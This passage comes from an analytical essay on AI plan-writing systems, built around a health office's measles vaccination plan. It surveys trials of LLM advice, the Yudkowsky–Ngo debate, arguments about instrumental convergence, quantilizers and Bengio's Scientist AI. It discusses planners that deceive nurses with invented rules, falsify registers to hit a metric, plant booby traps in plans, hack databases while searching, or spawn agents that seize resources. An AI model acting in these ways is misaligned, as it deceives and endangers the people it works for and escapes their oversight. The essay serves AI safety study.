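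Much of the loss happened before the models gave any advice. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 66% to 73% of their conversations with participants, partly because people left out symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with incomplete information. More was lost afterwards, because many participants left relevant conditions that the models had suggested out of their answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions that participants finally listed, 38.7% were correct, so they picked out the correct suggestions hardly better than chance.

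Bean and colleagues also ran the experiment with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did, and how well they did on a scenario showed no relationship to how hard real people found it. A planner has to estimate P(action | plan, executor), and the obvious method is to have a language model play the nurses. This experiment suggests that doing so could make the nurses look much more capable than they are.

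The participants only imagined being ill, and the models date from 2024. Newer models would probably do better on their own, but Bean and colleagues thought it unclear whether people using them would also do better.

Running a business involves many more decisions than whether to call an ambulance. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) randomly divided 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs into two groups. According to ICTworks (2024), a website about technology and development, one group received a standard business guide and the other could consult a GPT-4 mentor over WhatsApp. The experiment lasted five months, according to an early summary by Otis and colleagues.

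The later journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no detectable average effect on revenues or profits. Owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse because of the mentor, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%. The difference seems to have come from which pieces of advice the owners chose to carry out, rather than from the questions they asked or the advice they got.

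People may follow only part of a plan. The simple version of the formula leaves this out, because it assumes that the nurses either follow a plan or ignore it, and that ignoring it does no harm. If plan A calls for closing the morning clinics and spending the time on home visits, and the nurses only close the clinics, coverage may end up lower than if the office had never asked for a plan. The planner therefore has to predict whether people will use the plan and which instructions they'll follow.

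Advice can also fail because the person can't do what it describes. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, had 153 people with little laboratory experience work alone on a series of biology tasks. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. All of them could use the internet, and about half could also use the leading language models of mid-2025. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not significant.

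So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no benefit.

The results are very different when the task is to produce an answer on a screen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. A novice can complete such a task by copying the model's answer, with nothing left to carry out.

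The three trials show how little a good text may achieve when its author has a poor model of the reader, and they are evidence against assuming that a capable model's advice steers whoever receives it. But none of them tested a planner trained on the results people got from its advice, so we can't tell from them how much more a planner with a good model of its readers could achieve.

### Clear instructions, persuasion and deception

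A planner that recommends plan B over plan A has predicted what the nurses will do and chosen a plan to fit, without trying to change their behavior. It could instead keep plan A and write it so that more of the nurses follow it.

A planner could get more nurses to follow its plan by making the instructions clear. The plan might list which nurse visits which street on which evening, and include a map, so that nurses wouldn't have to work out the details after a long shift.

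It could also use persuasion. The document might open with an account of last year's measles outbreak and the true number of children the visits would protect. More nurses would then follow the plan because they had come to think it was worth the trouble.

Or the document could deceive nurses by warning that the ministry will close any clinic below 85%, when the ministry has no such rule. More nurses would then follow the plan because they were afraid of losing their jobs.

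If each version raised the chance of the nurses following plan A to 60%, each would score 0.58. A planner that selects by the formula alone has no reason to prefer the map to the lie, and would choose the lie if it worked on slightly more nurses.

One way to draw the line is to ask whether the nurses would still act as planned if they knew everything the planner knew about a passage, including why it was there. The map passes this test and the invented rule fails it. Persuasion can pass or fail. The outbreak story passes if it is typical of what measles does, but not if the planner picked the most frightening case because it predicted that readers would overreact. A document can also fail even if every sentence in it is true, for example if it promises overtime pay but leaves out that the money runs out in month six.

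Human review of a plan protects other people from its lies much better than it protects the reviewers. If the plan instructs the nurses to tell parents that vaccination is compulsory when it isn't, the nurses can read the lie in the plan, and any nurse who knows the law can refuse to repeat it. But a lie aimed at the nurses themselves works only if they fail to notice it.

The knowledge that would let a planner manipulate people might also help others detect the manipulation. Richens and Everitt note that researchers have used causal models to define deception and manipulation formally, and that sceptics doubt these definitions are practical because such models are hard to learn. They reply that a sufficiently capable agent must already have learned a causal model, and that people can extract it. A developer could then, in principle, use the planner's own model to check whether a passage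 works by making nurses believe something false. This is still a distant prospect, since they tested their extraction method on simulated tasks with one yes-or-no decision and two hidden yes-or-no variables, which are far simpler than a health district.

### The 99% and the 1%

In the second session of the 2021 debate, Ngo suggested that a plan has one component that cooperates with the people who carry it out and another that works against them. He agreed with Yudkowsky that the two aren't fundamentally different and that nobody could cleanly separate them. But he thought training might make the cooperative component much larger, for instance if the system could output only a short, high-level description of each plan. He then asked whether developers could get a planner to spend 99% of its time on the problem itself and 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. He was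 asking about systems that can plan and do research better than humans, not about AI without any limits.

Yudkowsky answered that the distinction people see between a good part and a bad part may not exist inside the AI. In his example of a time machine that makes paperclips, producing paperclips and deceiving the people next to it are both outputs that lead to more paperclips.

Ngo reasonably replied that the categories didn't have to be fundamental for the AI, because training could produce a rough division between them. Evolution gave humans a significant internal split between moving around and thinking, although both are things that people do. If training produced a similar split in a planner, the blurred boundary wouldn't matter much.

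Yudkowsky also answered that 1% may be too much. He said that a system that designs microscopic machines and spends 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators is lethal, and that the share would have to be so small that the system never finished the thought. He had replaced manipulation with killing, which makes the point look stronger than it is. A planner that spends 1% of its time on how to word things for tired nurses is not lethal. But he was right that a share of time is a poor measure of danger. The invented ministry rule takes up one sentence of a forty-page plan, which is far less than 1%.

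Ngo later summarised Yudkowsky as believing that no training regime could produce the 99-to-1 split. Yudkowsky corrected him, saying he meant only the regimes that people would come up with first, in the short time he expected them to have. He also thought that an AI that was superhuman at engineering but not at manipulating people was perhaps possible, but that developers would not get one by default.

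Ngo suggested estimating how likely the split is by comparing how much extra reward a system would get from starting to model humans with how much it would get from becoming better at engineering. Yudkowsky objected that abilities can appear without any reward for them. Evolution rewarded humans for chipping hand axes and outwitting other people, and the resulting brains could also build nuclear power plants, which evolution had never rewarded.

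This is a good objection to treating the reward as all that matters, but Ngo's comparison is still useful, and the formula lets us work it out for the health office. If the planner improved plan A until it always worked when the nurses followed it, its score would rise from 0.34 to 0.37. Doubling the chance that they followed it would instead raise the score to 0.58, a gain eight times as large. For a DNA sequence that a technician retypes exactly, nearly all the reward comes from improving the design. Ngo's hope is therefore much more plausible for a molecule-designing planner whose developers score only its designs than for one whose score depends on what overworked nurses decide to do.

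## How much selection a working plan needs

If one in eight of the plans that health officials might write would get the district to 95% coverage, the office could probably find a working plan by drafting a couple of dozen. If only one in a million would, someone or something has to do far more selecting. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky proposed a way to measure how much. Rank all the possible outcomes by preference, count those at least as good as the one achieved, and divide by the total. This gives the chance of doing as well by picking at random, which he converted into bits:

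bits = log₂(1 / chance of doing as well at random)

He noted that the same measure works for plans. Each bit of selection halves the share of plans that are good enough, so a plan in the best thousandth holds about 10 bits and a plan in the best millionth about 20. A program that drafts a thousand plans and keeps the one with the highest score applies about 10 bits. This selects for whatever the score measures, so a plan that is one in a thousand at raising the figure in the register may be ordinary at getting children vaccinated.

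### The starting distribution

A number of bits has meaning only relative to a starting set of plans. If the forty pages contain 80,000 characters and a machine picked each one at random from the 26 letters and a space, producing that exact document would take about 380,000 bits of selection. Many other documents would work equally well, so a working plan needs fewer bits, but still an enormous number, most of which only make the text readable. If the starting set is instead the plans that experienced health officials would write, and one in a thousand of those would reach 95%, a working plan needs about 10 bits.

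Yudkowsky pointed out that people usually judge solutions against their own level of intelligence without noticing. They give no credit to a solution that seems obvious to them, even if a chimpanzee would never find it. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later review of optimisation measures, makes the baseline explicit by including a default distribution, which can be the outcomes one expects if nobody acts.

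When Yudkowsky's post appeared, the economist Robin Hanson remarked that wealth and power also let people achieve unlikely goals, and Yudkowsky answered that he didn't equate intelligence with a raw number of bits. Another reader complained that the measure doesn't account for how many attempts the search took. Both objections are good reasons not to measure intelligence in bits. They matter less for judging a plan, since the office needs to know how unusual the plan is, however much effort it took to find.

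### Random plans that succeed

In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rob Bensinger imagines drawing plans at random from all those that could be written in some formal language, weighted by length. The drawing stops at the first plan that would achieve a superhumanly ambitious technological goal. His example is fast whole-brain emulation, which means running a working copy of a brain on a computer at high speed. He thinks carrying out that plan would very probably kill everyone.

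One of Bensinger's reasons is that a project this hard usually requires knowledge and technology that could do many other dangerous things. The other is that resources and power are useful for almost any goal. A larger budget, more staff and more legal authority would help the health office whether it wanted to vaccinate children or build roads, and either project is more likely to succeed if nobody can stop it. AI researchers call this instrumental convergence. Bensinger expects most plans that achieve a sufficiently hard goal to involve gathering and controlling as many resources as possible, including the food, water and sunlight that people need. People would also threaten the plan, because they could build a rival AI.

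Bensinger claims this only of the vast majority of successful plans, not all of them. He suggests that the claim seems strange because nearly all the impressive plans we know of came from humans, who have similar values and ways of thinking. For example, an official who wants more children vaccinated never considers overthrowing the ministry. He believes AI developers are on course to build systems whose plans are closer to random draws than to the plans of very clever humans.

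The alignment researcher John Wentworth makes a similar argument in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, Raymond Arnold's fictionalised version of a conversation between them. Wentworth imagines asking an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, for a plan to cure cancer. He argues that most plans that might work involve acquiring resources, and that most ways of acquiring resources are hostile to human values. He explains that a general drive to achieve a goal takes few bits to specify, while human values are complicated and take many.

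Suppose, with invented numbers, that one plan in a thousand would cure cancer, and that one in a million of those would do it without hurting people. Finding a plan that works then takes about 10 bits of selection, and finding one that is also harmless takes about 30. A score that measures only whether the cancer goes away can't supply the other 20 bits. Arnold considers a researcher who hopes to read the oracle's plans and throw out the bad ones. If the researcher asks for a hundred working plans, the chance that even one of them is harmless is about one in 10,000, and the researcher would still have to recognise it.

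But the conclusion depends entirely on the one-in-a-million figure, and neither Bensinger nor Wentworth supports that figure with more than an intuition. When officials write plans to raise vaccination rates, most of the plans that work are harmless. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that none of the leading defences of instrumental convergence establishes a version strong enough to show that AI systems would disempower humanity.

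### Ngo's substitution test

In the comments under Arnold's dialogue, Ngo tried replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks, ranging in difficulty from winning a chess game against a grandmaster to taking over the galaxy, with founding a billion-dollar company in between. He thought the argument clearly fails for chess, very likely fails for writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's and probably fails for proving the Riemann hypothesis. He was willing to concede it for taking over the galaxy. Since the argument's wording is the same for every task, he asked what about curing cancer puts it on the dangerous side.

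Several readers answered that chess is safe only because a chess program can do nothing except choose legal moves. A planner that knows about the rest of the world has more options. One reader imagined an oracle that advises a player to ask the opposing grandmaster about his trip to Madrid. The grandmaster had an affair there, concludes that the player knows, and loses on purpose. Ngo agreed that highly agentic systems would win more reliably, but argued that a system can play very well without being highly agentic, so selecting for good chess need not produce a highly agentic system.

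One reader proposed that where the danger starts depends on how hard the task is and how closely it involves the real world. On this view, proving the Riemann hypothesis is less dangerous than founding a large company, which is also hard but involves the world at every step. Ngo found this sensible but asked why the danger should start at that level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level. Another reader admitted that nobody knows the exact threshold, but thought that building a company to sell a real product against established competitors must be past it. The reader argued that an AI able to outwit those competitors is not far from realising that it could outwit people in general.

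Ngo was asking about the first AI able to do a given task, and he pointed out that abilities can arrive in different orders. Humans took over the planet without first solving the Riemann hypothesis, because evolution shaped them to build societies rather than to do mathematics. An AI might be much better at science than at gaining power. He expected this argument to stop being useful once systems are general enough to do both easily.

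I think his test succeeds against the argument as Wentworth states it, which would apply just as well to chess. The reply about involvement with the world is good, but it changes the argument by making the danger depend on what the planner knows and which actions it can choose from, as well as on how rare a successful plan is.

### Plans that create agents

One reader of Bensinger's essay agreed that his random plans would be deadly, because most successful ones would involve running a powerful AI. Full instructions for emulating a brain might fill a library, while a program that works them out could be much shorter. If short plans are the most likely to come up, most successful ones would consist of running such a program and following its output. The reader thought this made the argument less informative and nearly circular, since it begins with plans for doing something difficult and ends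 with the danger of running an unknown superintelligence.

Bensinger replied that this only adds a step to the explanation. He prefers to place the danger in the sequence of actions, because someone who pictures a dangerous program may think it will be harmless if it can't act. Dangerous actions stay dangerous when people carry them out. That's correct, but the reader's remark is still useful to anyone reviewing plans. A health office can refuse any plan that tells it to run a program nobody understands, and if the reader is right, this rule alone would exclude most of Bensinger's collection.

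The rule might also exclude every plan that works. A long comment under Arnold's dialogue argues that people can't write out a plan for a very hard goal in advance, because too many things might happen. If the health office checked its progress every month and planned for only two possible results each time, a two-year plan would have to cover nearly 17 million sequences of results. Scientific research is even harder to plan, since a surprising experiment may call for new concepts, and the planner would have to think them up for every surprise that might occur.

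A plan can avoid this by including something that thinks about the results as they arrive. So for a sufficiently hard goal, an oracle might find no plan, run out of time or memory, recommend running another AI, or ask for constant updates and give one step at a time. In the last two cases, people's safety depends on whichever system keeps doing the thinking. According to the comment, cancer might be an exception if a huge amount of fast trial and error could cure it.

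The health office already has people who can think about results as they arrive. The plan can therefore replace millions of branches with one instruction, "Meet every month and send the team where coverage is lowest", and the nurses and officials can make the remaining decisions. So the argument applies mainly to goals that people couldn't reach by their own reasoning, even with good instructions.

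It is hard to say how far good instructions can go. Readers of the dialogue debated in its comments whether a perfect chess book could let a beginner beat Magnus Carlsen, one of the strongest players ever. One was sure it couldn't, because Carlsen would still see more moves ahead and the beginner would still blunder. Another thought the best possible book might teach a hundred new concepts, each making positions much easier to judge. The second reader added that an author who could predict Carlsen perfectly would need only half a page to list the moves, though that list would be as fragile as the outcome pump's.

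*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* tells a story in which a language model with no goals writes a plan that creates an agent. The model has no memory between questions, and each answer takes it the equivalent of about ten seconds of human thought. A user asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model replies with a few lines of code that query the model for a list of ideas, query it again for a program to carry out each idea, and run all the programs.

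The user reads the code and decides not to run it. The essay then describes what might have happened if the user had run it. The code might have crashed, or ordered far too many paperclips. Or one of the programs might have noticed that nothing coordinated the others, and rewritten the whole arrangement to keep records and share results. The improved version would then have spread to other computers, shut down its less organised copies and kept getting better at producing paperclips. The original model never wants any of this. It suggested the code because code that repeatedly prompts a capable model for ideas is a good way to get things done.

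A critic commented under the essay that it builds an elaborate explanation from a high-level intuition and presents the result as an argument. The critic also said it is clearly false, on any reasonable definitions, that how agentic a system is has nothing to do with how powerfully it optimizes. The first complaint seems right to me about the later part of the story, which requires a long series of lucky improvements. Programs that call a language model in a loop and run what it writes are also common now, and the loop alone doesn't make them take over computers.

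The beginning of the story is more convincing. A planner with no aims can recommend setting up something that has them, because that works. This needn't involve software. The health office's plan might include hiring a firm and paying it for every child the register shows as vaccinated. An official could read and approve that step in a minute, but the firm would choose its methods later, and some of them might change only the register, without vaccinating any children.

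### The system that writes the plan

Alex Turner, an AI researcher who wrote his doctoral thesis on instrumental convergence, objects to the idea that the danger comes from the set of possible plans. In *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, he argues that Bensinger has confused two claims. Instrumental convergence says that most goals give an AI reasons to do similar things, such as seek power. Bensinger's claim, which Turner calls "success-conditioned convergence", is that most plans that achieve a hard goal are dangerous, whatever the AI's goals.

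"Most plans" means nothing until each plan has a probability, and people get plans from particular systems, not by sampling from everything that could be written. An AI that hates lying will assign high probabilities to different plans than an AI that hates people. Turner therefore treats Bensinger's weighting by length as an assumption about how AI systems choose plans. He uses "psychology" to mean anything that affects how a system chooses, including its goals and search methods.

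Turner writes the assumption he finds behind such arguments as a rule for choosing a plan p:

f(Plans) = the p in Plans with the highest SuccessProbability(p)

He compares this with a rule that picks the safe plan most likely to succeed. The second rule will usually succeed less often, and he calls the difference the alignment tax. If the health office's best plan of any kind had a 90% chance of success and its best honest plan had 85%, the tax for honesty would be five percentage points. The size of the tax depends on the world, but whether the planner accepts the lower chance of success depends on how it chooses. If nobody can achieve a goal safely, no planner can avoid the danger. When safe plans are just as good, as with the map and the invented ministry rule, any danger comes from the planner.

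Turner considers it a valid conjecture that training a system hard for success would, by default, make it select dangerous plans, partly because there are so many of them. He doesn't conclude that advanced AI will be safe.

A commenter under his essay replied with an example from physics. Two containers of gas are connected by an open sliding door. If you close the door, you won't trap more than 55% of the particles on one side, because almost no arrangement of particles is that uneven. In principle you could track every particle and move the door fast enough to let them through in only one direction, but you won't, so counting arrangements explains the result perfectly well. The commenter had no firm view on whether AI planners are like this, and thought the possibility of a safer distribution doesn't settle the question.

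Another reply, from 2026, accepts that we draw from plan-writing systems and not from plans, but adds that the world that makes most successful plans dangerous also affects which systems training produces. Training corrects false beliefs because they lead to bad predictions, but it may leave a wrong goal uncorrected because a system with that goal may do well on every training example.

Turner is right about the logic. But unlike someone closing a door on a gas, developers see many of their systems' plans and change the training when they dislike what they see. Whether that is enough depends on what the training rewards, which we can't learn by counting plans.

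### Quantilizers

If the danger depends on the distribution that plans come from, a designer could start from a distribution people already trust and select only a little. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, worked out the mathematics, and the institute's *New paper: “Quantilizers”* (2015) summarises her proposal. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution, such as the plans that people would be likely to write. It ranks these plans by score and picks one at random from the top fraction, q, which might be a tenth. A maximizer would instead take the single highest-scoring plan.

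Suppose the health office had a million plans of the kind its officials write, perhaps from a system trained to imitate them. A random choice among the million picks each plan with a chance of one in a million. A quantilizer with q set at one in a thousand chooses among the top thousand, so each of those has a chance of one in a thousand. No plan has become more than a thousand times as likely as before, and the expected harm can't have grown by more than that either:

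expected harm ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of an ordinary plan

This holds for any kind of harm, including kinds nobody thought to put in the score. Suppose an ordinary plan has a one in ten million chance of causing a disaster. If q is one in a thousand, the selected plan's chance is at most one in 10,000. If q is one in a billion, the formula gives a limit of 100, which is useless because no probability can exceed 1.

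Every bit of selection doubles the limit, so a guarantee that starts from a risk of one in ten million disappears after about 23 bits. The real risk may be far below the limit. It reaches the limit only if the harmful plans all score near the top, but that can easily happen when the score is wrong. Suppose the score is the register's coverage figure, and 100 of the office's million plans would quietly strike unvaccinated children off the register. Those 100 might well score highest. An official choosing at random would pick one of them once in 10,000 times. A quantilizer would pick one of them one time in ten if it chose from the top thousand plans, and every time if it chose from the top hundred.

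Ryan Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) restates Taylor's proof that no other method gives a better guarantee under these assumptions. Adding a penalty for unusual plans doesn't improve the guarantee, because a planner that maximizes the score minus the penalty still tends to settle on one particular plan, which may have a hidden flaw of any size. Carey adds that quantilizing is worthwhile only if doing somewhat better than people is enough, and if whatever people care about shows up either in the score or in how they ordinarily behave. If the best ordinary plans score hardly better than the rest, it makes more sense to imitate people.

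Taylor found that quantilizers do badly when they have to choose repeatedly. One reason is that the limit can grow with each choice. If the health office used a quantilizer each month to choose a new plan from the top tenth, the limit could grow tenfold every month, rising from one in ten million to certainty in seven months. She also found problems when ordinary actions often have very good or very bad results.

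A quantilizer is partly protected against choosing plans that create agents. Building a maximizer can be an excellent way to get a high score, but a quantilizer will hardly ever choose to do it if people hardly ever would. This was more reassuring in 2015 than it is now, because people's ordinary plans already include delegating work to AI agents.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* objects that a quantilizer's benefits are small relative to its risks. Ten bits of selection may multiply the harm by a thousand, and a developer who wants better plans could gain more by training a larger model for longer. A reply points out that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that don't select from a starting distribution, and only for tasks where that distribution is safe and a little selection is enough.

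Raising measles vaccination may well be a task of this kind. If one in a hundred of the officials' plans would reach 95% coverage, the office needs about 7 bits of selection, and a disaster risk of one in ten million rises to at most one in 100,000. Whole-brain emulation is different, because nobody has written a plan that achieves it. If fewer than one in a billion human plans would work, Taylor's guarantee can't cover the selection needed to find one, even if ordinary plans are extremely safe. The plan might still be harmless, but we could no longer infer that from the safety of ordinary plans.

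People can sometimes trust an extremely rare result for other reasons. For example, a computer can check every step of a formal mathematical proof, however unlikely anyone was to find it. Nobody can check a plan for emulating a brain that way, because whether its steps work depends on how the world and the people in it respond.

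## What the plan is selected for

Suppose two AI systems each give the health office plan B, in the same words. One chose it because it predicted that sending the office this plan would lead to the highest coverage. The other writes whatever an experienced health official would probably write, which in this case is plan B. Which system the office used makes no difference to the children this time, but it might on the next request. If a false threat from the ministry would get more nurses to comply, selecting for coverage favors a plan that includes one, while imitating officials produces one only if officials usually make such threats.

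### Four targets

The most direct way to score a plan is by the outcome of handing it over:

score = chance that the district reaches 95% if the office receives this plan

The earlier calculation gave 0.34 to plan A (home visits) and 0.58 to plan B (record checks), so the planner prints plan B. The handover score counts every effect the document has, including any fear or false belief it causes in the nurses.

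A more cautious developer could score each plan as though people will carry it out faithfully:

score = chance that the district reaches 95% if the staff follow this plan exactly

Plan A now gets 0.90 and plan B 0.70, so the planner prints plan A. The score is calculated on the assumption that every nurse complies, so inventing a ministry rule or flattering the head nurse doesn't raise it. This removes the reason to persuade readers to adopt the plan. But the calculation doesn't assume that parents will open the door, so telling them that vaccination is compulsory could raise plan A's score above 0.90. Frightening the vaccine supplier into serving this district first could also raise it. The execution score therefore still rewards steering everyone the plan affects except the staff who follow it.

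A planner that assumes the nurses will obey chooses the plan that the real nurses would probably ignore. It also has no reason to include checks on whether they are following the plan, because in its calculation they always are. Proposals for off switches have run into a similar problem. An AI that plans as though nobody will ever press the switch may leave it out of its next design because the switch seems useless.

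The "if" in the score should also mean "if someone made an ordinary district follow the plan". Suppose districts hire a hundred extra nurses only when the ministry has tripled their budget, and nine in ten districts with a tripled budget reach 95% whether or not they hire anyone. A planner that looks only at districts where people followed a hundred-nurse plan will give that plan 0.90, even if the extra nurses achieve nothing.

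Developers could also keep the real district out of the calculation and use an imagined one:

score = chance that this plan would bring the district described in the request to 95%

Suppose the request describes a district with plenty of nurses and an 80% chance that they would follow either plan. Plan A scores 0.74 and plan B 0.58, so the planner prints plan A. A plan can score higher by manipulating the imagined nurses and parents, if the description has enough detail for the planner to predict how they would react. Nothing that happens in the real office affects the score.

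Or the score could leave out coverage altogether and measure resemblance to competent human work:

score = chance that a competent official would write this plan in answer to the request

If 60 in 100 officials would write plan B, the planner outputs plan B. Coverage affects the choice only because the officials had it in mind, and anything else they had in mind, such as a bigger budget for their own department, affects it too. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, point out that a model imitating people is imitating agents with goals, and may pick up goals nobody mentioned in the request. They add that a request can lead the model to imitate many kinds of people, not all of them benevolent.

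Developers can also select plans by human approval, a target with difficulties of its own.

### Stating the goal

A reader of Yudkowsky's arguments asked why people couldn't just request plans that would succeed if someone executed them. Another reader replied that somebody has to define "succeed" as a precise score, which will leave out much of what people want. This is the outcome pump problem again, because a planner scored on the register's figure could succeed by telling staff to remove children from the register.

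The execution score can even make such instructions more likely. A planner using the handover score has to allow for the clerk refusing to falsify the register, while a planner using the execution score assumes that the clerk obeys. But the real clerk can still refuse, and the second planner had no reason to write anything that would overcome a refusal, so people may be better able to reject its instructions.

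A planner might be safe if people gave it only narrow tasks that they could define completely, but the person who replied about goals doubted that such tasks would be enough to protect the world from dangerous AI. A plan that could do so would probably be very large, hard to undo and affect many things people value. Raising measles vaccination is much closer to a narrow task. The office can ask for vaccinated children rather than entries in a register, forbid lies to parents, and protect the budgets of other clinics. It may still forget something, but it has a good chance of noticing and correcting the omission.

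The first reader then asked why good values should be harder to learn than competence. If training rewards acceptable answers while people can still judge them, the reader suggested, perhaps the system will keep giving them on harder questions. The other reader answered that nearly any long-term score rewards competence, but very few reward exactly what people value. The first reader largely agreed, and suggested that an approximate score may work only while the AI has little power compared with its teachers. That is a good reason not to count on values carrying over, but it doesn't show that they never will.

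### The hypothetical planner

Ngo proposed planning for imagined situations during the second session of the 2021 debate. He described a system that takes a situation and a goal, and prints a plan for getting from one to the other. When the situation is imaginary, the plan would reach the goal if anyone used it there, but the system isn't trying to achieve anything in its own surroundings. Ngo thought this made it different from an agent that pursues goals where it is.

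Yudkowsky accepted that one could coherently describe such a system and try to build it. He said it would be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous", but he doubted training would produce it. Natural selection favored humans who passed on their genes, but humans came to care about other things too. Similarly, training on imagined situations might produce a system that cares about more than those situations. Even a system that cared only about imagined situations might print text that would kill or corrupt its imagined operators, and that text might do the same to its real readers.

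Yudkowsky then supposed that someone feeds this seemingly safe planner a description of the actual world. Only its input has changed, and it hasn't begun to care about anything. Yet its plans now fit our world, and he said it had become the "big old dangerous consequentialist" that people had imagined before. He offered this as an exercise to show that the danger came from the structure of planning, not from an inner concern with reality.

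Soares said that some listeners would still see a difference, because the planner only describes plans while the frightening system carries them out. Yudkowsky agreed that this is a difference, but said the planner is one line of code away from being the frightening system, and so is liable to be dangerous in many of the same ways.

The health office example supports his point about the input. When the request describes the real district, where the nurses have only a 30% chance of following plan A, the planner switches to plan B, just as it would under the handover score. If the description also covers how nurses respond to threats, the planner has a reason to add the threat. An office that wants a plan it can use will nearly always describe its real district, and so lose most of the protection. It could keep some by describing the roads, clinics and parents but not the people who will read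 the plan.

The argument is weaker about aims. The office's next request isn't part of the description, so making the office depend on the planner gains nothing. Somebody also still has to add Yudkowsky's one line of code. The health office can decide not to add it, but it can't stop someone else with the same planner from doing so.

### A trap in the plan, or harm before there is one

In a discussion about requesting plans that would succeed if executed, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes described two accidents that could follow when someone asks an AI for a plan to build nanobots (microscopic machines). He set aside the danger that other people might misuse a similar system.

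In one possible accident, the AI prints a booby trap that looks like a nanobot plan. To rule this out, people would need to be confident that the AI is trying to write the plan they asked for, which Byrnes considered equivalent to solving the whole alignment problem. Otherwise they would have to understand the plan well enough to spot a trap, though they weren't clever enough to write the plan themselves, an approach he called "awfully fraught". Choosing a better score doesn't remove the risk, because a booby trap means the system is selecting plans by something other than the score its developers chose.

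In the other accident, the harm happens while the AI is still looking for a plan. Byrnes argued that when a plan requires new insights, only something like an agent can find it. The system has to decide which articles to reread and which possibilities to think through, and it may set itself smaller goals, such as learning more about the chemistry of boron. It could pursue that goal harmlessly by reading an article, or it could take over other people's computers to study boron faster. Byrnes knew of no way to build a powerful system that would definitely take only harmless steps.

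A health planner that lacked a count of working refrigerators might likewise break into the ministry's database to get one. This would improve its plan, and the officials reading it would find nothing wrong. None of the four scores prevents this, because each rates only the finished document and not how the planner arrived at it. The danger depends on how much searching the task takes, and writing what an ordinary official would write takes very little. A planner without a network connection also has few ways to cause harm while it works.

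Another participant thought posing the problem correctly was the more central difficulty. Byrnes leaned toward thinking the other difficulty was more central, or that the two were equally so, but said that a workable approach has to solve all these problems at once.

### Predicting instead of planning

Developers could avoid selecting plans by building a system that only predicts. Bengio and colleagues propose such a design, called Scientist AI. One part, the world model, produces competing theories to explain the data. Another part takes a question and a possible answer, and returns the probability that the answer is true, averaged over the theories and weighted by how well each is supported. The health office could ask whether plan A would reach 95% if the office adopted it, and a well-informed system would return 0.34.

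Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, the ability to act and goal-directedness. Their Scientist AI would be intelligent, but it could only return probabilities, and they designed its training to avoid giving it goals. They count a system as goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another. A program trained only to match its observations as well as possible has no such preference, but it would have one if its training gave double weight to one category.

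Training would adjust Scientist AI's parameters to fit a fixed set of data, and the effects of its answers on the world would not feed back into training. The data and starting assumptions would determine one correct probability for each properly posed question, so the system could not choose among correct answers based on their effects. It would also keep no memory between questions, so it couldn't continue a project from one question to the next.

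Its answers would still affect people, and this can make more than one answer correct. Suppose the ministry funds only districts that the system expects to succeed, and a district succeeds if it gets the money and fails if it doesn't. Either forecast would then come true, so accuracy alone can't determine which one the system gives. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking what would happen if the forecast had no effect, for example because someone deleted it at once. The office can still ask about plan A this way, because the plan is part of the question and only the forecast stays hidden.

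Bengio and colleagues also consider whether a theory in the world model could contain a hidden agenda. Longer theories start with a lower probability, which halves with each extra bit of description. Ten bits of hidden instructions would make a theory about a thousand times less likely from the start, and a real agenda would probably need many more bits. This is a good argument about the ideal calculation, but a real network would only approximate it. The methods they rely on had so far handled only theories in particular fields, short enough for a fairly small network to write.

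A team led by Bengio has since developed the case further in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), which argues separately for the accuracy of the predictions and the safety of the system's outputs. Both arguments rely on a technical definition of honesty, under which a predictor's answers depend on its starting assumptions, the kinds of model it can represent and its data, and not on any score for what the answers will cause. LawZero, the nonprofit that released the work, describes the result in its announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), as a mathematical framework for prediction without goals.

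LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that developers train present assistants to please, which teaches them to "care" about the consequences of their outputs. In this report's terms, they learn something like the handover score, with a pleased user in place of a vaccinated district. By contrast, an honest predictor, if developers could build one, would have no reason to lie to the nurses, the parents or the official reading the forecast. An office that wants plans to achieve something gets no such assurance from any of the four scores.

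An honest forecast can still be a bad plan to follow. Suppose the office asks what happened in a district where the vaccination rate on the register rose to 95%. Given the odds used earlier for the outcome pump, the right answer is that a clerk almost certainly removed unvaccinated children from the register. If the office followed that answer as advice, it would be using the predictor as an outcome pump. But the office can also ask whether the children were really vaccinated. Bengio and colleagues designed Scientist AI to distinguish what someone wrote from what is true, so its answer should be that they probably weren't.

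The office could draft a thousand plans, ask for the probability that each would work, and keep the best. The predictor would still have no preference about vaccination, but the office and the predictor together would be applying about 10 bits of selection toward whatever outcome the question defines as working. Bengio and colleagues warn that asking Scientist AI for action plans could bring back the risks of goal-seeking even without a reward, either because picking likely plans resembles maximising a reward or because a hard goal pushes the search into loopholes in the safety rules. A user who kept asking what to do next, carried out each answer and reported the results would have built an agent. Bengio and colleagues propose using Scientist AI itself as a guard to block questions and answers that seem too likely to cause harm.

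### Plans better than any human's

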